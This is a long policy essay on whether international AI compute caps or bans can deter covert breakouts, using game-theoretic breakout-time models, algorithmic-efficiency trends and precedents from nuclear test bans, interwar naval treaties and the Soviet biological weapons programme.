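Forethought leans towards starting with fewer chips instead, and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later if this proved safe, but would find it hard to scrap valuable data centres they had already built. But a covert programme can copy software more easily than it can obtain chips, which is a drawback of this approach.

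### How fast a rival can recover

Having fewer chips slows the cheater, but it also leaves the victim with less to restart with. Under a compute cap, developers still have experienced staff and working clusters, and could quickly switch chips from other uses to research. Under a ban that lets developers keep chips to serve customers, the hardware remains but the research teams may have dispersed. If the ban removed the chips, the victim would have to recover or replace them and rebuild its data centres.

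The next table adds assumed delays to the invented example. It shows how much further ahead the cheater gets between the discovery of the breach and the rival's return to full speed. The cheater uses all of the chips in cases where they remain, and has only its 0.5 hidden units where they are gone.

| Agreement | Cheater's speed (points a month) | Rival's speed while preparing | Rival's delay | Lead gained during the delay |
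|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, other chips kept | 10 | 3.16 | 1 month | 7 points |
| Ban, other chips kept | 10 | 0 | 3 months | 30 points |
| Ban, other chips removed | 0.71 | 0 | 12 months | 8.5 points |

If the chips stay in place, the rival recovers much better under the cap, mostly because the delay is shorter. The cheater would gain 21 points under the cap if the delay were three months, and 10 points under the ban if it were one month. A ban could therefore remove much of this disadvantage by keeping research teams and some clusters working on safety. A quick recovery also matters more under the cap, because lawful progress keeps shortening the breakout time.

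If the ban removes the chips, the rival takes a year to recover but loses less than a month's worth of unrestrained progress, assuming the cheater doesn't rebuild any faster. If the cheater had secretly prepared and got its 100 units back four months before the rival, it would gain about another 40 points. The danger is then much like Schelling's race to rearm in a disarmed world. Governments could reduce this danger by storing the chips where neither side could recover them first, and by watching the factories that make new ones.

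The choice of agreement also affects sabotage. If companies keep their chips, the rival knows where to strike, but an attack would also cut off ordinary customers. If the ban has removed the chips, any large cluster still running is a violation and probably serves few innocent users, but the rival would have to find it first.

### Chips that refuse forbidden work

Aarne and Petrie compare agreements in which secure chips report their activity with agreements in which the chips block forbidden training. Under the second kind, changing the chips' rules would require cryptographic signatures from all or most of the parties, so a government couldn't suddenly unlock its chips and leave the agreement. It could still make new chips without locks, but that would take time and give others a chance to react.

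Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think that reporting alone would probably be more stable, because locks also restrain the victim. If one government secretly found a way around the locks, its rival would have to unlock its own chips before responding, and might need the cheater's signature to do it. In their earlier example, cheating is worthwhile if it gives at least a 74% chance of winning. If the chips only report, the rival can respond immediately and the cheater's chance stays near 50%. If locks delayed the response enough to raise that chance to 80%, the expected payoff from cheating would be 1.08, compared with 1 for complying.

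With reporting alone, both sides keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, so a single breach could start a full race overnight. Locks would be better if a very short breach could be decisive before anyone had time to respond. Aarne and Petrie considered that implausible in April 2025, but Forethought fears it could happen in the 2030s if the stock of chips keeps growing.

Plan A's encrypted messages avoid part of the problem with locks, because the victim can stop the cheater's chips while its own keep running. A similar system could also help with ambiguous violations, such as when a government says it has lost some chips. The other governments could insist on permanently withholding the permission those chips need to run. An honest government would lose nothing further, but hidden chips would be useless unless their owner had broken the locks.

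After a small but clear breach, the cheater could accept more intrusive inspections for a while to rebuild trust. A rival is much more likely to demand this than to start a race or bomb a data centre, and the prospect of such inspections may be enough to deter minor violations. If a small breach would gain a government 0.1 and the extra inspections would leave it 0.2 worse off than complying, a one-in-three chance of being caught and inspected would be enough to remove the expected gain.

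## Work out how long the agreement can hold

An agreement that deters cheating when the governments sign it can fail to do so two years later, even if neither government has changed its aims and the inspectors work as well as before. During a pause, factories keep making AI chips, and researchers may keep finding better ways to use them. Both shorten the time a cheater needs, leaving the other side less time to notice and respond.

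### How new chips shorten the window

In Gan's main case, a leading country and a follower six months behind stop developing more capable AI for 36 months, but their computing power still doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the speed at which either country could do secret research doubles every twelve months.

Gan first finds the shortest response window the agreement can survive. Deterrence needs at least 0.383/w findings a month, where w is the window in months, and the governments will pay for at most 0.0556. The two are equal when:

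w = 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

The window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. If the leader can restart immediately, the agreement can hold only while the follower would need at least 6.89 months to catch up.

Now suppose the follower starts cheating d months into the pause. After v months of secret work, the gap G changes at the rate:

dG/dv = −a × 2^((d + v)/12) − δG

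(This leaves out AI's own contribution to research, which Gan's full model includes.) The first term is the follower's own research, which doubles for every year the follower waits before cheating. The second is diffusion from the leader's existing models, which new chips don't speed up. Both countries have complied until month d, so the gap is the same then as on the first day. A follower that starts later therefore always catches up faster. If it waits long enough, its own research will close the gap in less than 6.89 months, or any other fixed minimum. This is Gan's Corollary 1.

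| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff from complying, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The follower's potential research speed doubles in the first year, but its catch-up time falls by less than a third because most of its early progress comes from diffusion. The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the monitoring would cost each government more than it gains from the agreement, so both would prefer an open race, which is worth 1.0.

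The follower's models are no closer to the leader's at month 18.9 than at the start, so governments that judged the agreement by comparing the two countries' models would see no warning. A deadline for inspectors to detect cheating would also become too long as time passed. If the follower started cheating at month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, they would meet a one-year deadline, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

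The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are invented, so the date of 18.9 months isn't a forecast. Gan also examines each date separately, without letting the governments look ahead. The prospect of renewing the agreement might make them more patient, but a government that expected the agreement to fail in its second year might start preparing in the first.

### What moves the date

| Change from Gan's baseline | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
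|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower gets 41% of its initial progress from diffusion, instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| Leader would win 55% of control in an open race, instead of 50% | 10.8 |

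If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts almost to the end of the pause. After month 31.8, a cheating follower could not catch up before the scheduled restart.

If the leader needs one extra month to respond, the agreement can hold for about four fewer months, because around month 18.9 the catch-up time is falling by only about a quarter of a month each month.

A follower with more compute of its own is harder to deter. It relies less on diffusion, so it catches up sooner and gains more from new chips. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up even on the agreement's first day, well below the 6.89 months required. Halving the cost of monitoring would reduce the minimum to 3.45 months, so an agreement between these two countries could at least begin.

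The last row concerns what each side expects from a race. A leader that would probably win a race gains more from both the race and the agreement, because Gan gives it the same share of control in each. The follower then gains less from complying and is more tempted to cheat. If the leader's share were only 45%, the agreement could last until month 25.7.

Some inputs have little effect on the date. If unrestrained AI needed 36 months instead of 18 to surpass human scientists in every field, the date would move only from 18.9 to 19.1.

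### When neither side is ahead

When two countries have equally capable AI, secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. If any lead is decisive, the other country has no time to respond, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. An agreement between equals is therefore possible only if a cheater needs a substantial lead to win.

Suppose the decisive lead is the progress an unrestrained programme would make in the first Δ months after the agreement begins. Research speed doubles each year, so a programme that starts d months into the pause is already 2^(d/12) times as fast. It covers the same distance in τ months, where:

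2^(d/12) × (2^(τ/12) − 1) = 2^(Δ/12) − 1

For a twelve-month lead, the right-hand side is 1. After a year of the pause, 2^(τ/12) is 1.5, so τ is 7.0 months. After two years, τ is 3.9 months. The window falls to the 6.89-month minimum at month 12.4. This is about half a year earlier than in the main case, because when the parties are equals, a cheater relies entirely on its own research.

At Gan's monitoring cost, the agreement can't begin if a six-month lead is decisive. If a decisive lead takes nine months, the agreement can hold until month 5.7, and if it takes 18 months, until month 22.8. So if Aschenbrenner is right to expect that a lead of a few months would be enough, this kind of agreement can't work unless monitoring becomes much cheaper or the chips stop accumulating.

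### Adding time with safety research

The governments can also extend the agreement by making it more valuable to both of them. In Gan's model, the follower normally learns about AI safety half as fast as the leader. An agreement could require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, with inspectors checking both. In a simulated 36-month pause, this requirement reduces the chance of a catastrophe by 32%.

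In the agreement game, the same reduction raises the payoff from complying to 2.6, as calculated earlier. Cheating is then less tempting, and the governments will pay for more monitoring. These changes cut the shortest workable window from 6.89 to 5.44 months, so the agreement can hold until month 25.5. The follower would catch up just as fast if it cheated.

Checking the safety research would also add to the cost of monitoring, and the extension disappears if that cost rises by more than about 27%. An increase that large might be hard to avoid, since inspectors would have to confirm that the safety research wasn't a cover for building better models.

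### What Plan A adds to the danger

Plan A deliberately lets computing power grow, so the same problem arises on a larger scale. Forethought compares the accumulating chips to dry tinder. It worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself because each version helps build the next.

This calculation uses two figures from the AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, to roughly 100 times its 2030 level, and then another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times (5²) as fast as in 2030. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times (5⁴) as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and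 less than a day in 2040.

These estimates assume stronger returns to compute than Gan does. With square-root returns, the explosion would be 10 times as fast in 2033, taking about five weeks, and 100 times as fast in 2040, taking less than four days. Both durations are still far below the minimum window in any version of Gan's model.

Banned algorithms add to the danger. Under Plan A, companies may invent new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A cheater could adopt all the banned ones at once. More countries and companies would also own enough chips to attempt a breakout, so each would have more rivals to fear.

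How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. If an unrestrained intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, making it faster does little additional harm. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, adding the chips could create the danger the plan is supposed to avoid.

### More chips or better software

If AI is to improve at all during the agreement, governments have to either let hardware grow and hold back software, as Plan A does, or freeze hardware and let software slowly improve.

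The AI Futures Project prefers hardware partly because a covert programme can copy an algorithm but not a data centre. Its other main reason is safety, since developers with plenty of compute can use methods that are less efficient but easier to supervise. For example, they could use very large models that reason in readable text, and forbid smaller models that reason in internal numbers nobody can interpret. The planners accept that the extra chips would be dangerous if the agreement collapsed, so they want each country to be able to destroy the other's data centres. That arrangement has to be dependable, because one of the planners estimates a chance of about 50% that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously deteriorates within ten years.

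Forethought agrees that readable reasoning is a large advantage, but expects people will eventually have to make less readable systems safe too. It suggests developing them slowly on a fixed stock of chips, with help from weaker AI that people can already supervise. To limit copying, developers could favour algorithms that work well only at very large scale, or design lawful software and chips together so that the software runs badly on anyone else's hardware.

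Plan A would also narrow the gap between the two countries. By Forethought's figures, China's compute would rise from a tenth of the United States' to more than half. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, China's own research speed would rise from about 32% of the American speed to 76%. In Gan's model, no agreement can begin at the baseline monitoring cost once a follower six months behind reaches 71% of the leader's speed. The comparison is rough, and Plan A's shared data centres might lower the monitoring cost. But it suggests that both the amount of extra hardware and its division between the countries weaken the agreement.

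Freezing hardware is better if the main danger is a sudden collapse of the agreement, while letting it grow is better if the main danger is a small covert programme. The same planner thinks collapse is more likely. This seems to favour Forethought's approach, unless governments would actually carry out the destruction that Plan A relies on.

### A fixed cap permits more each year

Gan's calculation assumes that both countries stop capabilities research, so only the chips shorten the window. If algorithms also improve, a cap on FLOP becomes less restrictive even when everyone obeys it.

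Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate by putting 179 models on a single scale of capability. They described each model's capability C as:

C = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the benefit of more training compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168 by comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta had trained the models in each generation with the same methods. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

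At that rate, it would take ln(100)/ln(6) = 2.6 years before a fixed cap permits what once took 100 times the compute. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues used, it would take 4.2 years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match capabilities others have already reached falls 16-fold to 60-fold each year, which would shorten the time to between 1.1 and 1.7 years.

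The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. A fixed cap would end that growth, but algorithms would keep improving. In Ho and colleagues' data, the leading models improved by 0.55 units a year, and algorithms alone would have supplied about 0.3. A cap that only stopped training runs from getting larger would therefore leave more than half of the usual progress.

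The sixfold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold, mainly because the three generations of Llama models imply different values of k. They also assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds smaller savings in small runs. For runs of about 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress may have reduced the necessary compute only twentyfold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field as a whole. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a design saves 10% at small scale but makes training four times as efficient at large scale. Algorithmic progress would therefore probably weaken a low cap more slowly than a high one.

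### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic has published direct evidence that capability can rise without enormous training runs. In December 2026, its chief science officer reported that the company had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still considered compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

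Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped any of those models. MIRI's limit of 10^24 would have stopped a run near 10^26. But if efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, by the middle of 2029 developers could stay within MIRI's limit and train a model equivalent to one that took 10^26 FLOP in December 2026.

The figure also makes covert training look easier. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform 10^26 operations in just under four months, and Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a government hiding that many. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN saw this as a serious problem for Plan A, which lets algorithms become public because inspectors are supposed to watch every cluster large enough to use them.

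One reply points out that "most" of the models need not include the strongest. Its guess is that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that newer methods would reduce this to 10^26. If dangerous capabilities require still larger runs, compute limits could remain useful for some time. Little public evidence supports this guess, and even 3 × 10^26 FLOP would take a government with 100,000 hidden chips less than six weeks.

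According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic had supported a threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for a Californian law, but since June has recommended 10^25. The threshold determines which models the rules cover and doesn't forbid larger ones, but a treaty's limits would become outdated in the same way.

If an agreement limited only one stage of training, developers could get around it by using another. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well after pre-training. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. MIRI's draft deals with this by counting reinforcement learning as training.

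### Keeping the breakout time constant

To offset a sixfold annual gain in efficiency, governments would have to divide the cap by six every year. MIRI's limit would fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 1.7 × 10^23 after one year and 2.8 × 10^22 after two. After 2.6 years it would reach 10^22, the level below which the draft exempts hobbyists. The threshold for registering a cluster would have to fall too, from 16 H100s to fewer than three after the first year. The cuts could become smaller if better algorithms helped less at low levels of compute, but inspectors would still have to search for ever smaller sites.

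Restricting research would make such steep cuts less necessary. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) recommend research restrictions even for a voluntary limit among companies. Otherwise, developers would build up algorithms they were not yet allowed to use, and anyone who broke the limit or stole the algorithms could advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues would still accept an imperfect limit, because the benefit of the delay may outweigh the harm from faster progress later.

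A falling cap keeps the permitted models the same distance from the dangerous level, but it doesn't stop a violator from getting faster as chips accumulate. The next table extends the invented example, in which a ban with the chips left in place gave a breakout time of 12 months. It assumes that chips, unless frozen, double every six months, and that research on algorithms, unless frozen, brings the dangerous level 30 points closer each year, a quarter of the unrestrained pace.

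| What the ban freezes | Breakout time at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, chips and algorithms | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Training and chips | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| Training and algorithms | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Training only | 12 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |

The table leaves out chips that arrive during the breakout, which would shorten it further. MIRI's draft restricts research but doesn't reduce the number of chips, so if factories kept producing at this rate, the result would resemble the third row. To keep the full 12 months, governments would also have to stop the stock of chips from growing.

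If a cap allows AI to improve, freezing the number of chips isn't enough to preserve the breakout time. In the example, lawful research on the 10 permitted units covers 76 of the 120 points in two years. To keep a 12-month breakout time, governments would have to reduce the chips a violator could use from 100 units to about 13 over those two years. From about month 26, the 10 permitted units alone would be enough to reach the dangerous level within a year, so governments would have to start cutting lawful research too.

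## Test the method on past bans and limits

The calculations so far use invented payoffs for a hypothetical AI agreement. Past agreements have limited nuclear tests, warships and biological weapons, and the same questions apply to them: what a cheater could gain, whether the other side's restraint increased that gain, how likely discovery was, and what response followed.

Nuclear testing is the closest precedent for the choice between a cap and a ban, because governments first capped the size of underground tests and later agreed to ban all tests.

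### The 150-kiloton cap

In July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the US chose that limit. Fred Iklé's arms-control agency recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Henry Kissinger raised it to 150 after learning overnight that the defence secretary would accept nothing lower.

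Seismic stations abroad could have monitored compliance with any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the Americans chose the highest because it barely affected their weapons programme. They could no longer hold much larger tests in Nevada anyway, because the explosions damaged buildings in Las Vegas. The limit also took effect only in 1976, so both sides had almost two years to test bigger warheads first. The Americans used the time to test prototypes two to seven times as powerful as the limit allowed.

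A cheater therefore had little to gain, and its rival was still testing too. Between 1976 and 1990, the United States held about 220 underground tests and the Soviet Union about 278. The Nixon and Ford administrations expected to notice repeated tests above the limit, and thought a single one would bring no great military advantage. Reagan's defence officials were more worried because most Soviet long-range missiles by then carried warheads of around 500 kilotons, and the officials thought tests at 300 to 450 kilotons could help improve them.

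### Sixteen years of argument over yields

Seismometers around the world detect any explosion of 150 kilotons. The difficulty was in measuring its size. Analysts used a formula of this form:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for local geology

They took A and B from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where the rock is hot and absorbs much of the shock. The colder rock under the Soviet test sites carries the shock further, so the same explosion looks bigger. The Americans had seen this effect in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

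The estimates also had random error. Analysts described them as accurate to within a factor of two, which meant that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

Random error gives a persistent cheater little protection. Suppose analysts set their alarm so that a country testing honestly at 150 kilotons would trigger it 5% of the time. A single test at 200 kilotons would trigger it about 20% of the time. But if the country held ten such tests and the analysts averaged the results, they would detect the cheating about 83% of the time.

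Averaging can't remove an error that affects every measurement in the same direction. In 1977, the US Air Force's scientific panel accepted that the formula needed a correction for geology, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. Soviet tests near the limit still looked larger than they were, and from 1981 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, as did roughly the same number of American tests when measured by the same methods.

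Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on a failure to allow properly for geology. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued instead that the Carter administration had adopted the correction for geology to avoid confronting Moscow, and noted that most of the suspicious tests came from one area of Kazakhstan. That clustering is weak evidence of cheating, because an error about the local rock would also produce it.

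In 1988, Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the Americans measure the yield of a US nuclear test with a cable buried near the bomb, a method the Reagan administration preferred to seismometers. According to press reports, the cable measurements put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit, while distant Soviet seismometers put it at 140, the planned yield. American officials said the test had complied with the treaty, and nobody seriously disputed this. The two governments brought the treaty into force in 1990, along with what the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes as their first agreement to share test data.

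A compute cap could have the same problem. Inspectors who estimate the size of a training run from a data centre's power use will make random errors, which they can reduce by combining methods. Three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, are together accurate to within a factor of 1.5. But if inspectors are wrong about how efficiently a country's chips work, every estimate for that country will be wrong in the same direction. They could reduce this error by watching each country run jobs of known size on its own chips.

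### What the test ban can't detect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It has never entered into force. Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, counts 178 ratifications, but the treaty still lacks nine of the 44 it requires, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Most countries nevertheless observe the ban.

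The test ban treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion, so inspectors may still have to argue over yields, even though any explosion is a violation. The Soviet Union held about 90 "hydronuclear" tests, which Russia defines as tests with a nuclear yield equivalent to up to 100 kilograms of ordinary explosive. A former Russian atomic energy minister did not count them as weapon tests, but the American government says all the negotiators understood the ban to cover them. Nobody can tell from a distance whether these tests have stopped.

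The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study by the research arm of the US National Academies, estimates a cheater's chances of hiding a nuclear test. In much of Asia, Europe and North Africa, the treaty's main seismic stations would have a 90% chance of detecting a 90-ton explosion in hard rock. A cheater who wanted a 90% chance of escaping detection would have to cut the yield to about 35 tons. The chance of escaping every time falls to 73% after three such tests and 35% after ten.

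A cheater could muffle the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In 1966, an American test of 380 tons in a salt cavity looked from a distance like one of about 5 tons. The committee expected a cavity in hard rock to shrink the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, though there is no known nuclear test in such a cavity. A previous committee had concluded in 2002 that a country could not confidently hide a test above one or two kilotons, even with a cavity. By 2012, better monitoring had lowered that limit to below one kiloton for most of the northern hemisphere.

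The committee then asked what tests of each size would be worth to a country that already had long experience of testing.

| Yield | Chance of hiding the test | What the country could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 ton | Good | Safety checks and confirmation of some simple designs |
| 1 to 100 tons | Depends on the location | Low-yield weapons |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Poor without a cavity, better with one | Compact weapons of up to 1 kiloton |
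| 1 to 10 kilotons | Very poor | Small thermonuclear weapons |
| Above 10 kilotons | None | New kinds of strategic weapon |

Russia or China would need several tests of more than a kiloton to be confident in a new kind of strategic weapon, and other countries would probably detect those tests. Smaller secret tests might produce battlefield weapons, which could threaten American allies, but the committee thought the United States could respond without testing. The 2002 committee had similarly concluded that small tests would add little to the threat Russia and China already posed.

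By Paul Nitze's standard of military significance, the ban is verifiable for strategic weapons because a country can't reliably hide a test large enough to matter. A 300-ton test was lawful under the cap, at 0.2% of the permitted yield, but under the ban it is a violation that a country might hide and learn something from.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

In February 2026, the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site. A monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded two small seismic events 12 seconds apart. The American government put the apparent yield at about 10 tons. Rombach calculates that the real yield would have been at least 200 to 400 tons if China had used a cavity in hard rock.

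Geology also makes this estimate uncertain. For the reported magnitude of 2.75, the National Research Council's two formulas for hard rock give a yield of 20 or 50 tons, depending on how well the ground carries the shock.

Nobody outside the governments has been able to settle the matter. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that the head of the treaty's monitoring organisation said his network could detect tests of about 500 tons or more, and that these events were far too small to identify. The Norwegian seismology institute NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test in images of the site. China denies the accusation. Rombach thinks the charge should be taken seriously, partly because China has offered no convincing alternative explanation.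 The treaty provides further ways to investigate small explosions, but nobody can use them until it enters into force.

China has an obvious reason to cheat. Before the ban, it held 45 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union, and its instruments were poorer. Because the ban kept that gap in place, a secret test is worth more to China than to a country with results from a thousand tests. Similarly, secret training is worth more to a follower in AI than to a leader who already has the better model.

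The same gap weakens the most obvious response, which is for the United States to resume testing too. Rombach argues that China and Russia would then also resume, and would learn more from it. The response would also be slow, because a simple American test would take six to ten months to prepare, a fully instrumented one two to three years, and tests for a new weapon up to five years. In the deterrence threshold, the chance q that the victim restarts is low because restarting would hurt the victim.

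U.S. actions have been mixed. In October 2025, Donald Trump announced that American testing would resume, though his energy secretary soon played this down. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Russia threatened to resume testing too. The United States has also tried to improve its detection. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes an experiment meant to show how a muffled test registers on seismometers. If China did cheat, more than five years passed before the United States said so in detail.

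### Overweight warships

The naval treaties between the world wars limited warships but left the shipyards open. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships and aircraft carriers and mostly stopped building new battleships for ten years. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the Americans gave up 771,000 tons of large warships, the British 591,000 and the Japanese 415,000. Competition then moved to heavy cruisers and submarines, whose numbers the treaty didn't limit. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the limits to both.

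Rivals could count the hulls in a shipyard but couldn't weigh them, and each government declared its own ships' weights. The treaties made those figures harder to check by defining a ship's weight as what it weighed fully manned and armed but without fuel. This definition was fairer to navies that had to cross oceans, but no ship was ever in that condition, as the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) notes.

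Several governments cheated on the weight of their warships. Japan's four Mogami-class cruisers were probably the worst case, according to the blog. Japan declared them at 8,500 tons each, but they actually weighed about 11,000, according to Wikipedia's *Mogami-class cruiser*. Over four ships, that is about 10,000 undeclared tons, or roughly one extra cruiser. An overweight ship might beat one that complied with the limits, but it could not change the balance between fleets.

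American restraint in shipbuilding probably helped Japan more than Japan's hidden tonnage did. Japan built close to its limits, while the United States stayed well below its own until the mid-1930s. The American cap worked partly like a halt because the United States chose not to build up to it.

Japan also designed the Mogami-class ships so that it could later replace their 6.1-inch guns with 8-inch guns, which weighing the ships would not have revealed. It made the change once the treaties had expired. A government could likewise buy data centres that comply with the rules but would suit a later breakout.

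Countries caught breaking the Washington Naval Treaty faced little punishment. France exceeded its battleship allowance in the treaty's last years. According to Wikipedia's *Washington Naval Treaty*, France responded to British objections by saying that Britain had itself signed a naval agreement with Germany. By then, none of the powers wanted to quarrel over tonnage with a possible ally.

The treaties ended through lawful withdrawal. Japan wanted equality with the United States and Britain, and in December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice. Japan and Italy refused to sign a replacement treaty in 1936, which contained what Naval Gazing (2019) calls escalator clauses, allowing members to exceed the limits if an outsider did. In 1938, after Japan refused to say what it was building, the United States, Britain and France used such a clause, without waiting for proof, to raise the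 limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Japan was building the Yamato, at well over 60,000 tons, and kept its true size secret for most of the Second World War.

Rebuilding took years. Japan began the Yamato in November 1937 and finished it in December 1941, seven years after giving notice. The United States began its first new battleship, the North Carolina, in October 1937 and finished it in three and a half years. If the other navies started promptly, they had time to respond before the one that broke out first could win. But the long pause had weakened the industries they needed. Britain had lost so much of its capacity to make armour plate that it ordered some from Czechoslovakia.

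The blog argues that critics are unfair to call the treaties useless, or harmful to Britain and America, even though the cheating was extensive. As a judgement about the cheating, this is reasonable, because the treaties kept the number of battleships down for more than a decade and the violations were small compared with the tonnage that the navies scrapped or never built.

### A ban without inspectors

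In July 1969, Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere. The United States announced the end of its own biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, the Americans and Soviets negotiated a final text that dropped the British draft's ban on research and its on-site inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

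The Soviet Union signed the convention and greatly expanded its programme. NDU Press (2016) dates the decision to expand to between 1969 and 1971, just as the Americans were stopping their own programme. Altogether, the Soviet programme employed as many as 65,000 people between 1928 and 1992, according to a review, quoted by the Australian bookshop Abbey's, of Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's standard history.

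Much of the evidence suggests that Soviet leaders didn't believe in American restraint, although that restraint may have made their biological weapons programme more attractive. American intelligence had used Dmitri Polyakov, a double agent in Soviet military intelligence, to pass on the false story that the United States was secretly continuing its own work. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think this deception may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Soviets seem to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because of the deception, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

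The Soviet leaders may have thought they were choosing between an open race (R) and being left behind (S), when they could have had mutual compliance (C). Inspections might have corrected this belief. But Soviet scientists had also persuaded their leaders that genetic engineering would make new weapons possible, so the programme might have grown anyway.

The first strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outside experts argued about the cause for years. The Soviet Union had been falsely accusing the Americans of germ warfare since 1949, as Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, and this record made accusations of this kind easier to dismiss. Proof came only in October 1989,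 when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain.

The convention had then been in force for about 175 months. One decisive finding in that period suggests a rate of about 0.006 a month, though a single event is a poor basis for an estimate. In the invented AI example, that rate would give a 62% chance of finding a covert programme that needed 170 months, which is enough to deter cheating under a ban that removes the chips. It would give only a 7% chance of finding one that needed 12 months, below the 50% required. People who know a secret do eventually talk, even in a closed state, but a government that relied on them would need a very long response window.

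The response was weak too. The United States and Britain raised the matter privately, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation. Western experts visited some civilian sites, but Russia never opened its three main military laboratories. Senior Russian officials have since again denied that the programme was offensive. In the deterrence formula, a punishment that mild puts P close to C and the threshold close to 100%.

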